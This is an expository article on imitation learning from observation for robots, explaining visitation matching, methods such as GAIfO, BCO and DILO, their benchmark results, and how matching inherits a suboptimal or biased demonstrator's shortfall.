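# Imitation from Observation with Suboptimal or Biased Demonstrators: What Matching Assumes and Where It Fails

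## Learning from what a demonstrator did, without its actions

Imitation from observation is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, the imitator, learns a skill from a record of a demonstrator performing it. The imitator is usually a robot or a program in a simulated world. The record contains the situations the demonstrator passed through, as camera frames or measured positions, but not the commands that produced them. Research papers usually call the demonstrator an "expert", whether or not it performs well.

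People use imitation learning because the main alternative, reinforcement learning, can be hard to apply. In reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down a score for behaviour, and the agent tries things until it finds behaviour that scores well. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that this trial and error can be costly or unsafe on a real machine. The score can also be hard to write. For example, showing a robot how to load a dishwasher is easier than defining a well-loaded dishwasher.

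### States, returns and visits

Sikchi, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *A Dual Approach to Imitation Learning from Observations with Offline Datasets*, gave a robot arm a simple task that illustrates the basic terms. The arm holds a strawberry over a table and has to bring it to a bowl in the corner without touching any of four cups. The *state* $s$ describes the situation at one moment. Here it is the gripper's position over the table, given by two numbers, because the bowl and cups don't move. An *action* $a$ is a command to shift the arm slightly in some direction, and the arm receives twenty commands a second. A *policy* $\pi$ assigns a probability to each action in every state. The chosen action and the physics of the arm determine the next state $s'$.

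A *reward* $r$ scores each moment. One could give this robot 1 for every step it spends above the bowl and a large penalty for touching a cup. Later rewards count for less, because a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. The *return* of a policy is its expected discounted total,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s_t, a_t) \mid \pi\,\big],$$

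and an optimal policy is one with the highest achievable return. The imitator in the strawberry task never receives $r$. It has only the recordings.

The usual summary of such recordings is the *visitation distribution* (many papers write "occupancy measure"), the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state:

$$d^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

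The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. Take $\gamma = 0.9$. An arm that reaches the bowl after ten steps and stays there has $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of its visitation at the bowl. An arm that dawdles and needs twenty steps has about 12%. If the only reward is 1 per step at the bowl, the two returns are about 3.5 and 1.2, which are the same shares divided by $1-\gamma$. This holds for any reward that depends on the state alone:

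$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^\pi(s)\, r(s).$$

*State-pair visitation* counts moves instead of places:

$$d^\pi(s,s') = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\ s_{t+1} = s' \mid \pi).$$

If two arms circle a table in opposite directions, each starting at a random point on the circle, they visit every point equally often but never make the same move. Their state visitation is therefore identical, and only pairs of consecutive states distinguish them. Sikchi and colleagues use these pairs because the next state depends on the current state and the action, so a pair contains information about the unrecorded action.

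### Why the actions are missing

When actions are recorded, the simplest method is behavioural cloning, which treats imitation as supervised learning. Training raises the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded action in each recorded state. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning from Observation* that the resulting policy is fragile. One wrong action can put the robot in a state that no demonstration covers, where the policy has no data to guide its next choice, and it drifts further off. Cloning also cannot be used without action labels. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, reserve the word "demonstrations" for records with actions and call records without them "observations", though most of the field is less strict.

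Video is the most familiar case of missing actions. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) reviews learning from head-mounted cameras, which film hands and objects at close range and capture the order of the steps in a task. The video contains no robot commands, and the images alone do not fully determine the forces involved. Engineers can try to reconstruct the actions by estimating the hand's pose in each frame and translating it into robot motion. According to *Ego4WAM* (2026), this requires both accurate hand reconstruction and accurate camera tracking, and every failure reduces the amount of usable data.

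Unlabelled video is still useful. In the same experiments, pretraining on video alone raised a robot model's success rate on the RoboDojo benchmark from 3.15% to 9.45%. A training stage that used labelled human video and robot data, without the video pretraining, reached 6.42%. These results are evidence that unlabelled video helps, but all three success rates are too low to show that it is enough.

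Sometimes the demonstrator's actions are recorded, but the learner cannot use them because its body works differently. A motorised arm, for example, could not directly use a log of the muscle signals in a human arm. Burnwal and colleagues note that even between robots of the same shape, one with a low speed limit cannot reproduce the commands of a fast one, although it may be able to pass through the same positions. In other cases the actions are not recorded at all. In *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) mention privacy rules that permit filming the effects of people's behaviour but not logging what each person did, and extra sensors that are too expensive.

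### Four assumptions and two limits

Bob Price and Craig Boutilier worked out an early theory of learning from state transitions in 2003 and named it implicit imitation. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis attribute four assumptions to them:

- *Observability*: the imitator sees the demonstrator's full state.
- *Analogy*: the two agents move in identical state spaces, so every state of one has a counterpart for the other.
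- *Abilities*: the imitator has the same actions available, with the same effects.
- *Objectives*: the two share their goals and would receive the same reward for the same transition.

The original is looser on the last point. Price and Boutilier (2003), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, write that they make "no explicit assumptions" about how the two sets of objectives relate, and add only that a demonstrator with closer goals is more useful. They can afford this because their learner knows its own reward function $R$. It uses the demonstrator mainly as a source of information about which moves are possible. The value $V$ of a state, meaning the best return available from it, then satisfies

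$$V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max\left\{\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'),\ \ \sum_{s'} P_m(s' \mid s)\,V(s')\right\},$$

where $P$ describes the effects of the learner's own actions and $P_m(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that the demonstrator moves from $s$ to $s'$. The learner compares its own best action with whatever the demonstrator did in that state, and its own reward scores both. If the demonstrator heads somewhere worthless, its term loses the comparison and has no effect. An imitator without a reward has no such filter, and for it shared objectives are a requirement.

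Analogy and abilities concern how similar the two agents are, and observability concerns the recording the imitator learns from. Even an excellent demonstrator can violate all three requirements. One common failure is a move that the imitator's body cannot make, and *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) proposes giving such moves less weight in training. However, Price and Boutilier's requirement on abilities covers only the actions that the demonstrator actually takes.

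Of these assumptions, only the one about objectives concerns the demonstrator's quality, and it does not cover competence. A demonstrator can have the objectives the imitator should have and still perform the task badly. Competence enters the 2003 model separately, in a remark that the demonstrator's policy is "presumably optimal".

Sikchi and colleagues' algorithm, DILO, matches state-pair visitation with the help of the robot's own past data. They state two limits, which correspond to the two halves of the problem, similarity and quality. First, DILO compares demonstrator and imitator by their raw observations rather than by what those observations mean, so both must observe the world in the same form. Film from a head-mounted camera, for example, does not match images from a fixed one. Second, DILO assumes an optimal demonstrator, whereas real ones, they write, show "a wide range of biases".

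Their experiments show how much preparation it takes to stay within these limits. In one version of the strawberry task, a person carried the fruit by hand while an overhead camera tracked it, and software converted its position into the robot's coordinates. Hand and gripper were each represented as a point on a plane, which removed the difference between the two bodies before learning began. In a harder task, repeatedly hitting a moving air-hockey puck, people made many mistakes, which the researchers removed from the demonstrations. Either step seems hard to apply to a large archive of videos of strangers cooking.

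Comparability and optimality can also fail independently. Only comparability fails when a flawless demonstrator is filmed from the wrong angle, and only optimality fails when a clumsy operator steers the imitator's own arm by remote control.

### Ways of falling short

A suboptimal demonstrator is one whose policy earns less than the highest achievable return. Nearly everyone is suboptimal by that standard, and in some domains, such as driving, the optimum is unknown. Even so, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, find that most imitation methods still assume demonstrators who are near-optimal or all equally good. A learner's chances of correcting suboptimal behaviour also depend on why it fell short, which the word "suboptimal" doesn't specify.

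The mildest reason for suboptimal behaviour is a random slip, as when a waiter who knows the way to the table jogs an elbow and spills some coffee. Slips scatter around the intended behaviour, so a large enough set of recordings reveals the intention. The standard model of human error represents such slips by making the probability of an action proportional to $e^{\alpha \cdot EU}$, where $EU$ is the action's expected utility. At $\alpha = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\alpha$ grows the choices approach optimal.

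Demonstrations are sometimes suboptimal because the interface limits the demonstrator. For example, a joystick may control only some of a robot arm's axes at a time, so the person steering it has to stop and switch modes to use the others. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) distinguish such constrained demonstrators from unskilled ones in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*. Constrained demonstrators reach the right goal and choose well among the actions $\mathcal{A}^e(s)$ that the interface permits, but the robot is capable of other actions too.

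Other interfaces limit what a demonstrator can show in other ways. *Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that a robot wrist can turn through several full revolutions to unscrew a lid, while a human wrist cannot. In *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026), a human operator succeeded in only about 40% of attempts at a precise insertion under the default ratio of hand movement to robot movement. A finer ratio raised the success rate, so the first figure reflected the interface settings as well as the operator's skill.

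A systematic bias is harder to deal with than random slips. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Because these errors all go in the same direction, more recordings only make them look more deliberate, and a learner that expects random noise will conclude that the person prefers to smoke. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) models bias and randomness separately. The demonstrator acts on $r(s,a) + \epsilon(s,a)$ instead of the true reward $r(s,a)$, so $\epsilon$ shifts its behaviour, while another parameter sets how randomly it chooses. Pan and colleagues compare their own method with eight earlier imitation methods and judge four of them unable to handle errors with this kind of structure.

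The last reason is that the demonstrator may have different information or beliefs. For example, a diner might cross town to a noodle shop without knowing it has closed. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, give the example of a driver who skids on an icy road, and observe that people tend to underestimate inertia. Such behaviour can be close to optimal for the world the person believes in.

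The demonstrator may also see something that the imitator does not. Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, had novices steer a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box. Those who saw a realistic hand succeeded in 320 of 600 trials (experts managed 360 of 400). Those who saw only points at the joints and fingertips, with thumb and index finger highlighted, succeeded in 441 of 600. The researchers then trained policies on the successful trials. The highlighted-finger recordings gave the lowest success rate of the three novice groups (46.3%) when the policy observed the scene through a depth camera, but the highest (57.3%) when it received the positions of the points instead. The two policies also differed in network design, so sharing the demonstrators' view may not account for the whole change.

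A recording seldom shows which of these reasons applied. An older list by Kaiser and colleagues, cited in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020), sorts faults by their appearance, with entries such as "unnecessary actions" and "incorrect actions", but an unnecessary action could come from a slip, a bad joystick, a habit or a doubt. For *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024), 40 non-experts each guided a robot through putting toppings on ice cream, and 34 succeeded. Fourteen shook the jar slightly after picking it up to check whether the gripper held it firmly, and 17 first poured out only a few toppings to check whether the jar was above the ice cream. Both habits look like noise in the trajectories, and the paper concludes that perfect demonstrations with random noise added are a poor substitute for human ones.

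## How visitation matching works

Visitation matching compares two distributions over moves. The recordings supply samples of the demonstrator's state-pair visitation, $d^E(s,s')$. The imitator's own, $d^\pi(s,s')$, depends on its policy $\pi$. Training looks for the policy that brings the two closest:

$$\min_\pi\ D_f\big(d^\pi(s,s')\,\|\,d^E(s,s')\big).$$

The divergence $D_f$ is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The formula has no reward term, so a clumsy demonstrator's behavior counts as much as a skilled one's.

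Most methods pick $D_f$ from the family of *f-divergences*,

$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[f\!\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)\right],$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(x)=x\log x$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $f(x)=(x-1)^2$ gives the chi-square divergence. Suppose a demonstrator passes a cup on the left half the time and on the right half the time, while the imitator always passes on the left. The ratios are 2 and 0, and the chi-square divergence is $0.5(2-1)^2+0.5(0-1)^2=1$. If the two agents swap roles, the imitator makes a move that the demonstrator never made. That move has a zero in the denominator of its ratio, and the divergence is infinite. This is a practical problem for methods that learn from old data, which is full of moves no demonstrator would make.

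Pairs of consecutive states can substitute for the missing actions because often only one action could have taken the demonstrator from the first state to the second. State frequencies alone contain much less information, and Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, warn that matching them can fail on cyclic tasks such as walking. Matching the pair frequencies also matches the state frequencies.

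The comparison does not depend on timing. Some earlier methods rewarded the imitator for resembling the demonstrator at the same time step, which works only if every demonstration reaches each stage of the task at the same time.

### Turning a classifier into a reward

Neither distribution comes as a formula. There are only samples, so a method has to estimate the mismatch from them. Burnwal and colleagues explain the usual approach for records with actions, and it carries over to pairs. Minimising the KL divergence is the same as maximising

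$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,s')\sim d^\pi}\left[\log\frac{d^E(s,s')}{d^\pi(s,s')}\right],$$

and this has the form of a return. The imitator collects a positive reward for moves that the demonstrator makes more often than it does, and a negative one for moves it overuses. A classifier can supply the ratio. After training on equal numbers of moves from both agents, an ideal classifier assigns each move the probability $d^E/(d^E+d^\pi)$ of coming from the demonstrator, and the ratio follows from that number.

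GAIfO, the algorithm that Torabi, Warnell and Stone first released in 2018, runs this as a loop:

1. Run the current policy and store its state pairs.
2. Train a discriminator $D(s,s')$ to output values near 1 for the imitator's pairs and near 0 for the demonstrator's.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with $-\log D(s,s')$ as the reward.
4. Repeat until the policy stops improving.

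If a move takes up 20% of the demonstrator's time and 10% of the imitator's, an ideal discriminator outputs 1/3 and the reward is about 1.10. If the percentages are reversed, the output is 2/3 and the reward drops to about 0.41. The policy shifts towards the move it makes too rarely, the discriminator retrains on the new behaviour, and at a perfect match it outputs 1/2 everywhere. *Mimicking Better by Matching the Approximate Action Distribution* (2023) identifies the Jensen–Shannon divergence as the quantity this procedure minimises. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, so it stays finite even when the distributions do not overlap.

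Torabi and colleagues tested GAIfO on simulated pendulums and walking robots. It performed about as well as GAIL, the method it adapts, which also receives the demonstrator's actions. When the demonstrations were recorded as images, GAIfO performed worse than the demonstrator but matched an agent that learned from the same kind of images with the true reward. This suggests that learning from images limited its performance more than the missing actions did.

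The loop requires the robot to run each new version of its policy, including the bad early ones, and the discriminator to stay informative throughout. Keeping the discriminator informative is still a problem. *FOCUS* (2026) describes adversarial methods of this kind as sensitive to discriminator stability and tuning.

A theoretical result in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (Sun, Vemula and colleagues, 2019) shows why the discriminator is hard to get right. The paper considers a discriminator that can represent any bounded function. In a very large observation space, modest samples from the demonstrator and from a perfect imitator will almost certainly have no observation in common. The discriminator can then separate them completely, just as it can separate a bad imitator from the demonstrator, so its output doesn't indicate which imitator is better. A discriminator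 that is too weak, however, misses real differences.

The FAIL algorithm restricts the set of discriminators and learns a separate policy for each time step. At step $h$ it keeps the earlier policies fixed, tries random actions, and looks for the policy whose next observations the discriminators can least distinguish from the demonstrator's. For $K$ actions and $H$ steps, the number of trajectories it needs grows roughly as $HK/\epsilon^2$ times the logarithm of the number of policies and discriminators under consideration. The learned policy's expected cost then exceeds the demonstrator's by at most about $H^2\epsilon$, plus a term for whatever the restricted discriminators cannot represent. The bound does not depend on the number of possible observations, so the result is useful for large problems.

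Sun and colleagues also built a family of problems in which any reinforcement learner needs on the order of $2^H$ trajectories to find good behaviour, where $H$ is the number of steps, while a learner with one recording of an optimal demonstrator needs on the order of $H$. For 20 steps, $2^H$ is about a million. They designed these problems to show the gap, so it will be smaller in ordinary tasks. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning from Offline Observation Alone* (2024) later adapted FAIL to bring a learner to the states that an existing dataset covers.

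### Guessing the missing actions

Another way to handle missing actions is to infer them, as *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) does. Its method, BCO, doesn't match visitation, but it is a baseline for nearly every method that does.

In BCO, the robot acts at random before it sees any demonstration and records what each action did. From this experience it learns an *inverse dynamics model* $P(a\mid s,s')$, the probability that action $a$ produced the move from $s$ to $s'$. It then uses the model to label each move in a demonstration with the most likely action, and trains a policy on the labelled moves by ordinary behavioural cloning. This takes no further trial and error, and the robot can reuse the model for the next task. An optional extension, BCO($\alpha$), runs the cloned policy for a while, retrains the model on the new experience, and repeats.

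The model's weak point is its training data. A robot acting at random rarely visits the states a skilled demonstrator passes through, so the model must predict actions in situations unlike those it was trained on. Cloning adds its own errors, which build up as the robot drifts from the demonstrated states. In the GAIfO experiments, BCO did very well at keeping a double pendulum upright but poorly at swinging a pendulum up, hopping and walking. Torabi and colleagues suggest that swinging up requires several exact actions in a row, and that an early mistake in walking keeps the robot from reaching the later part of the skill.

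Sikchi and colleagues add that BCO learns a policy only at the states the demonstrator visited, which wastes any information in the robot's own past data about how to recover from other states.

### Matching with old data

The offline data consists of the robot's own past moves and the actions it took, and can be of any quality. If the robot can't run new policies, it can't use GAIfO's loop, because the first step samples from the current policy.

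Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching*, made state matching work in this setting with an algorithm called SMODICE. Let $\rho$ be the visitation distribution of the offline data. The log-ratio in the KL divergence splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{d^\pi(s)}{d^E(s)} = \log\frac{\rho(s)}{d^E(s)} + \log\frac{d^\pi(s)}{\rho(s)}.$$

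The part with $\rho/d^E$ compares two fixed datasets, so a discriminator can estimate it once, before policy learning, and supply a reward. Any error in the discriminator then stays in the reward throughout policy learning. The part with $d^\pi/\rho$ keeps the imitator close to its old data. SMODICE replaces this part with a divergence over states and actions, which is at least as large, so it minimises an upper bound on the mismatch.

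DILO, the algorithm from Sikchi and colleagues that assumes an optimal demonstrator, removes both the bound and the discriminator. Its derivation starts from $d(s,s',a')$, which counts a pair of states together with the action $a'$ that the agent takes next, in $s'$. Including the action brings the robot's physics, $p(s''\mid s',a')$, into the equations, though the action drops out by the end of the derivation.

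The first change is to compare mixtures. DILO blends both distributions with the offline data,

$$\mathrm{Mix}_\beta(d,\rho)=\beta d+(1-\beta)\rho,$$

and minimises the divergence between $\mathrm{Mix}_\beta(d,\rho)$ and $\mathrm{Mix}_\beta(d^E,\rho)$. The two mixtures are equal exactly when $d=d^E$, so the target stays the same. Mixing lets the offline data take part in the objective, and it also tames the infinite ratios. Suppose the imitator spends 20% of its time on a move that the demonstrator never makes, and the same move fills 10% of the offline data. Without mixing the ratio is $0.2/0$. With $\beta=0.5$, the value used in the experiments, it is $0.15/0.05=3$.

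Next, DILO searches over visitation distributions instead of policies. *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) gives the reason in its account of a related method: the objective is generally not convex in the policy, so a search can get stuck, but it is convex in the visitation distribution. The difficulty is that most distributions do not belong to any policy. A robot can't spend half its time in the kitchen and half in the garage without ever crossing the hall. DILO rules out such cases with *flow constraints*, one for every pair of states:

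$$d(s',s'') = \gamma\sum_{a'} p(s''\mid s',a')\sum_{s} d(s,s',a') \;+\; (1-\gamma)\,d_0(s',s'').$$

The left side is the share of time spent on the move from $s'$ to $s''$, whatever action comes next. The right side splits this share into the part from runs that arrive in $s'$ and take an action leading to $s''$, and the part from runs that start with the move, as given by $d_0$. The policy no longer appears in the problem, which now has a convex objective and linear constraints.

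There are still far too many constraints to handle one by one, so DILO moves to the *dual* problem. It attaches a number $V(s,s')$ to each constraint, a price for violating it. For problems of this kind one can solve for the best $d$ with the prices held fixed, and then adjust the prices. The first of these steps has an exact solution. Write $y=\gamma V(s',s'')-V(s,s')$. With the chi-square divergence, the best ratio between the two mixtures is

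$$w=\max\left(0,\ 1+\tfrac{y}{2}\right).$$

Substituting it back leaves a minimisation over $V$ alone:

$$\min_V\ \beta(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{d_0}\big[V(s,s')\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{Mix}_\beta(d^E,\rho)}\big[w\,y-(w-1)^2\big] - (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[y\big].$$

Everything in the dual depends on three consecutive states $s,s',s''$, which the demonstrator's recording contains. The dual has no constraints and does not involve the unknown distribution $d$ or the demonstrator's actions. It also requires fitting only a single function, instead of training a policy and a discriminator against each other. This form is exact when each action has one possible outcome. If outcomes are random, $y$ should contain an average over next states, which a single recorded triple only approximates.

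The quantity $-y=V(s,s')-\gamma V(s',s'')$ behaves like a reward. Apart from the effect of the objective's first term, which keeps $V$ from inflating, training pushes this implied reward towards 0 on moves from the offline data and to 2 or more on the demonstrator's moves. $V(s,s')$ adds up the implied rewards of a move and those that follow it, so a move the demonstrator never made can have a high value if it leads back to the demonstrator's path within a few steps. This is how DILO can learn the recoveries that BCO ignores.

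The last step turns $V$ into a policy. DILO clones the actions in the robot's own offline data, but weights each one by where it led:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\rho}\left[e^{\tau V(s,s')}\log\pi(a\mid s)\right].$$

With $\tau=3$, as in the experiments, an action whose $V$ is higher by 1 gets about 20 times the weight. DILO needs no inverse dynamics model because the offline data already includes the action that produced each move. For the same reason, it has no action to copy if none in that data leads where the demonstrator went.

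At the exact solution, the implied reward equals $2(1-w)$, which is positive for moves the imitator makes too rarely and zero everywhere once the match is perfect. With a perfect match, $V$ would therefore provide no way to rank actions. DILO avoids this because it takes $d_0$ to be uniform over all pairs in the offline data, and a policy that starts from anywhere in that data can't reproduce the demonstrator's visitation exactly. Sikchi and colleagues justify the choice differently, saying they want the robot to imitate well from any starting point.

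Fitting $V$ also takes care because a neural network tends to represent neighbouring states similarly, so the updates for $V(s,s')$ and $V(s',s'')$ can conflict. DILO uses a correction from earlier work, but its values can still diverge in some settings.

### What is lost without actions

Even a perfect match of state pairs can leave the imitator doing something different from the demonstrator. The KL divergence shows where the difference hides:

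$$D_{KL}\big(d^\pi(s,a)\,\|\,d^E(s,a)\big) = D_{KL}\big(d^\pi(s,s')\,\|\,d^E(s,s')\big) + D_{KL}\big(d^\pi(a\mid s,s')\,\|\,d^E(a\mid s,s')\big).$$

The left side is the mismatch that a learner with action labels could measure. Matching the pairs makes the first term on the right zero. The second term measures disagreement about which action produced each move, and a recording without actions contains no information about it.

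In a world with three states, the demonstrator cycles from $s_1$ to $s_2$ to $s_3$ and back to $s_1$. Two actions, $a_0$ and $a_2$, both lead from $s_1$ to $s_2$, and the demonstrator always takes $a_2$. An imitator that always takes $a_0$, or that chooses between the two with equal probability, produces exactly the same sequence of states, so it gets a perfect score under visitation matching.

An inverse dynamics model doesn't help. According to *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024), a model that assigns two actions equal probability will select each of them half the time. DILO can't separate them either, because $V(s_1,s_2)$ is the same whichever action led to $s_2$. The weighted regression therefore copies $a_0$ and $a_2$ in the same proportion as in the old data. If the robot took $a_0$ nine times out of ten at $s_1$ in that data, it will keep doing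 so.

This is often harmless. If each move has only one action that could cause it, the extra term is always zero. If the reward depends only on the states, the choice between $a_0$ and $a_2$ does not affect the return. Torabi and colleagues accept the ambiguity for GAIfO because they want the imitator to have the same effect on its surroundings as the demonstrator and do not mind which actions it uses.

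This matters when the actions themselves have effects an engineer cares about, such as energy use, motor wear, or force on a fragile object. Suppose $a_0$ uses 1 unit of energy and $a_2$ uses none. The robot is in $s_1$ on every third step, so the coin-tosser uses 1/6 of a unit per step on average and the robot that always takes $a_0$ uses 1/3, while the demonstrator uses none. More recordings would not reveal the difference. An engineer who wants to limit energy use has to add a penalty for it to the objective or record something that shows it.

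### How the methods compare

Sikchi and colleagues compared DILO with SMODICE and with ORIL, an older offline method that also trains a discriminator, on 24 datasets. Most came from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded behaviour from simulated robots. Each method received one demonstrator trajectory without actions, plus offline data. The offline data for the walking robots contained about a million moves from a random or mediocre policy, mixed with 200 good trajectories, or 30 in the "few-expert" versions. A random policy scores about 0 on the D4RL scale, and a skilled one scores about 100.

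| Task and offline data | ORIL | SMODICE | DILO | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, random + few-expert | 36.5 | −8.9 | 117.5 | 130.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium + expert | 65.3 | 56.9 | 90.5 | 88.8 |
| Door opening, cloned + expert | −0.3 | 1.5 | 105.6 | 103.9 |
| Hopper, medium + few-expert | 11.7 | 44.6 | 41.8 | 111.3 |
| Ant, medium + few-expert | 67.2 | 90.3 | 88.0 | 130.8 |
| Kitchen, mixed + expert | 0.0 | 48.3 | 44.0 | 75.0 |

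DILO had a higher average score than ORIL on all 24 datasets and a higher one than SMODICE on 18. It lost to SMODICE by less than five points on each of the other six, while many of its wins were large. Its clearest wins were on the simulated hand tasks, where SMODICE and ORIL scored close to zero on most datasets. Sikchi and colleagues attribute this to discriminators overfitting when observations have many dimensions or good data is scarce, which fits the earlier theory about discriminators that are too powerful.

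In the same results, cloning every action in the full dataset, good or bad, beat DILO on six of the 24 datasets, including all three in which the offline data for the hand came from people. On those tasks, a high score is weak evidence that the method learned anything from watching the demonstrator.

The robot experiments are more persuasive on this point. In the air-hockey task with a moving puck, DILO returned the puck in 9 of 10 trials, SMODICE in 4 and BCO in none. On the easier strawberry task, BCO sometimes did as well as DILO or slightly better. When they failed, BCO tended to knock over a cup, while DILO tended to move cautiously and stop short of the bowl.

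These were the leading results of 2024, and newer methods have since beaten them on several datasets. *IOSTOM* (Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues, 2025) also matches state pairs without a discriminator or an inverse dynamics model, and it substantially outperformed earlier offline methods across a range of benchmarks. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (Qu, Li and Zhang, 2026) compares its own method, TGE, with new runs of DILO and SMODICE. TGE rewards closeness to the demonstrator in a learned representation. On the four walking tasks with mediocre offline data and few good trajectories, the stronger version of TGE averaged about 107 and DILO about 67. *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching* (2024), which replaces the ratio-based divergence with a measure of distance, averaged about 71. But on door opening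 with cloned data, DILO scored 100.9 and TGE 11.2.

Scores for the same method also vary widely between papers. DILO's score for hammering with cloned data was 112.6 in its own paper and 54.3 in the rerun. SMODICE's score for the two-legged Walker2d robot, with random and few-expert data, was 107.2 in one paper and 17.0 in the other. These differences are larger than many of the gaps between methods, so a lead of a few points on one dataset is weak evidence that a method is better.

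Qu and colleagues also ran a test missing from the DILO benchmark, in which they removed the good trajectories from the offline data and left only the mediocre ones. DILO then averaged about 63 on the walking tasks, compared with 60 for a policy that cloned the mediocre data without seeing the demonstrator. TGE averaged about 80 but also fell well short of the demonstrator on most of the tasks. Much of the success on the standard benchmark therefore depends on offline data that already contains the right actions, and the demonstration serves mainly to identify them.

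## What an exact match inherits from the demonstrator

The matching objective contains no reward, so it is well defined for any demonstrator, good or bad. The demonstrator's optimality matters only for concluding that the matched behaviour is good. In *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models*, Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2021) take the usual approach of first assuming that the demonstrator is optimal under some unknown reward. They then use a bound on returns, which holds for any demonstrator, to argue that a small divergence means near-optimal behaviour.

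### The return bound

The bound uses the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac12\sum_s \big|d^\pi(s)-d^E(s)\big|.$$

This is the share of visitation that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they have no state in common. If the reward depends on the state alone, the difference in return between the imitator and the demonstrator is

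$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^E)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\big(d^\pi(s)-d^E(s)\big)\,r(s).$$

Both distributions add up to 1, so the differences in the brackets add up to 0. The positive ones sum to TV and the negative ones to −TV. Now let every reward lie between 0 and 1. The sum is largest when the reward is 1 wherever the imitator spends more time than the demonstrator and 0 everywhere else, and then it equals TV. Swapping the ones and zeros gives −TV. Therefore

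$$\big|J(\pi)-J(\pi^E)\big|\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{TV}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the highest possible return is 100, so a total variation distance of 0.01 means the two returns differ by at most 1.

Rafailov and colleagues state the bound for state-action visitation, with the largest reward in place of 1. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) proves a version with an extra factor of 2 because it also allows negative rewards. The state-only version above doesn't cover rewards that depend on the action, such as the penalties for energy use in the earlier three-state example.

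Training usually minimises a divergence other than TV, but when any of the common ones is small, TV is small too. For the KL divergence, TV is at most $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. Guaranteeing a gap of at most one point out of 100 this way requires a KL divergence of 0.0002 or less, which is a demanding target.

The guarantee for behavioural cloning is weaker. Suppose a clone's action probabilities differ from the demonstrator's by 0.01 on average, again in total variation, over the states the demonstrator visits. Xu and colleagues show that the clone's visitation can differ by as much as $0.01/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$ this limit is 1, the maximum possible difference, so the return bound allows any possible return. They don't conclude that matching is better overall, because its guarantee depends on how well training minimises the divergence. Sikchi and colleagues note that matching becomes exponentially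 harder as the number of state dimensions grows.

The bound limits the difference in both directions, so an imitator that matches the demonstrator closely can't do much worse or much better.

### Two sources of shortfall

Let $J^*$ be the best achievable return. The imitator's shortfall splits into two parts:

$$J^*-J(\pi)=\underbrace{J^*-J(\pi^E)}_{\text{demonstrator's own gap}}+\underbrace{J(\pi^E)-J(\pi)}_{\text{matching error}}.$$

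The return bound limits the matching error, which better discriminators, more offline data and longer training can all reduce. The gap between the demonstrator's return and the optimal return is fixed once the recording ends, and assuming an optimal demonstrator sets this gap to zero.

Take a delivery robot that learns from recordings of a person who chooses between two corridors. The short route returns 10 and the long one 6. The person is over-cautious and takes the long route 80% of the time, for an average return of $0.2\times10+0.8\times6=6.8$. (Whether caution like this is an error or a preference is a separate problem, which comes up later. Here the two returns already include everything that matters, safety too.)

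A robot that matches the demonstrator exactly also earns 6.8. If it gets the route frequency wrong by 0.05, it earns between 6.6 and 7.0. If the error is 0.01, it earns between 6.76 and 6.84. Better matching only brings the robot closer to the demonstrator's 6.8, which is 3.2 short of 10.

Training can even lower this robot's return. Suppose its initial policy chooses a corridor by coin toss, which gives an expected return of 8. As training reduces the divergence, the return falls to 6.8, so an engineer who tracks only the divergence would mistake the decline for progress.

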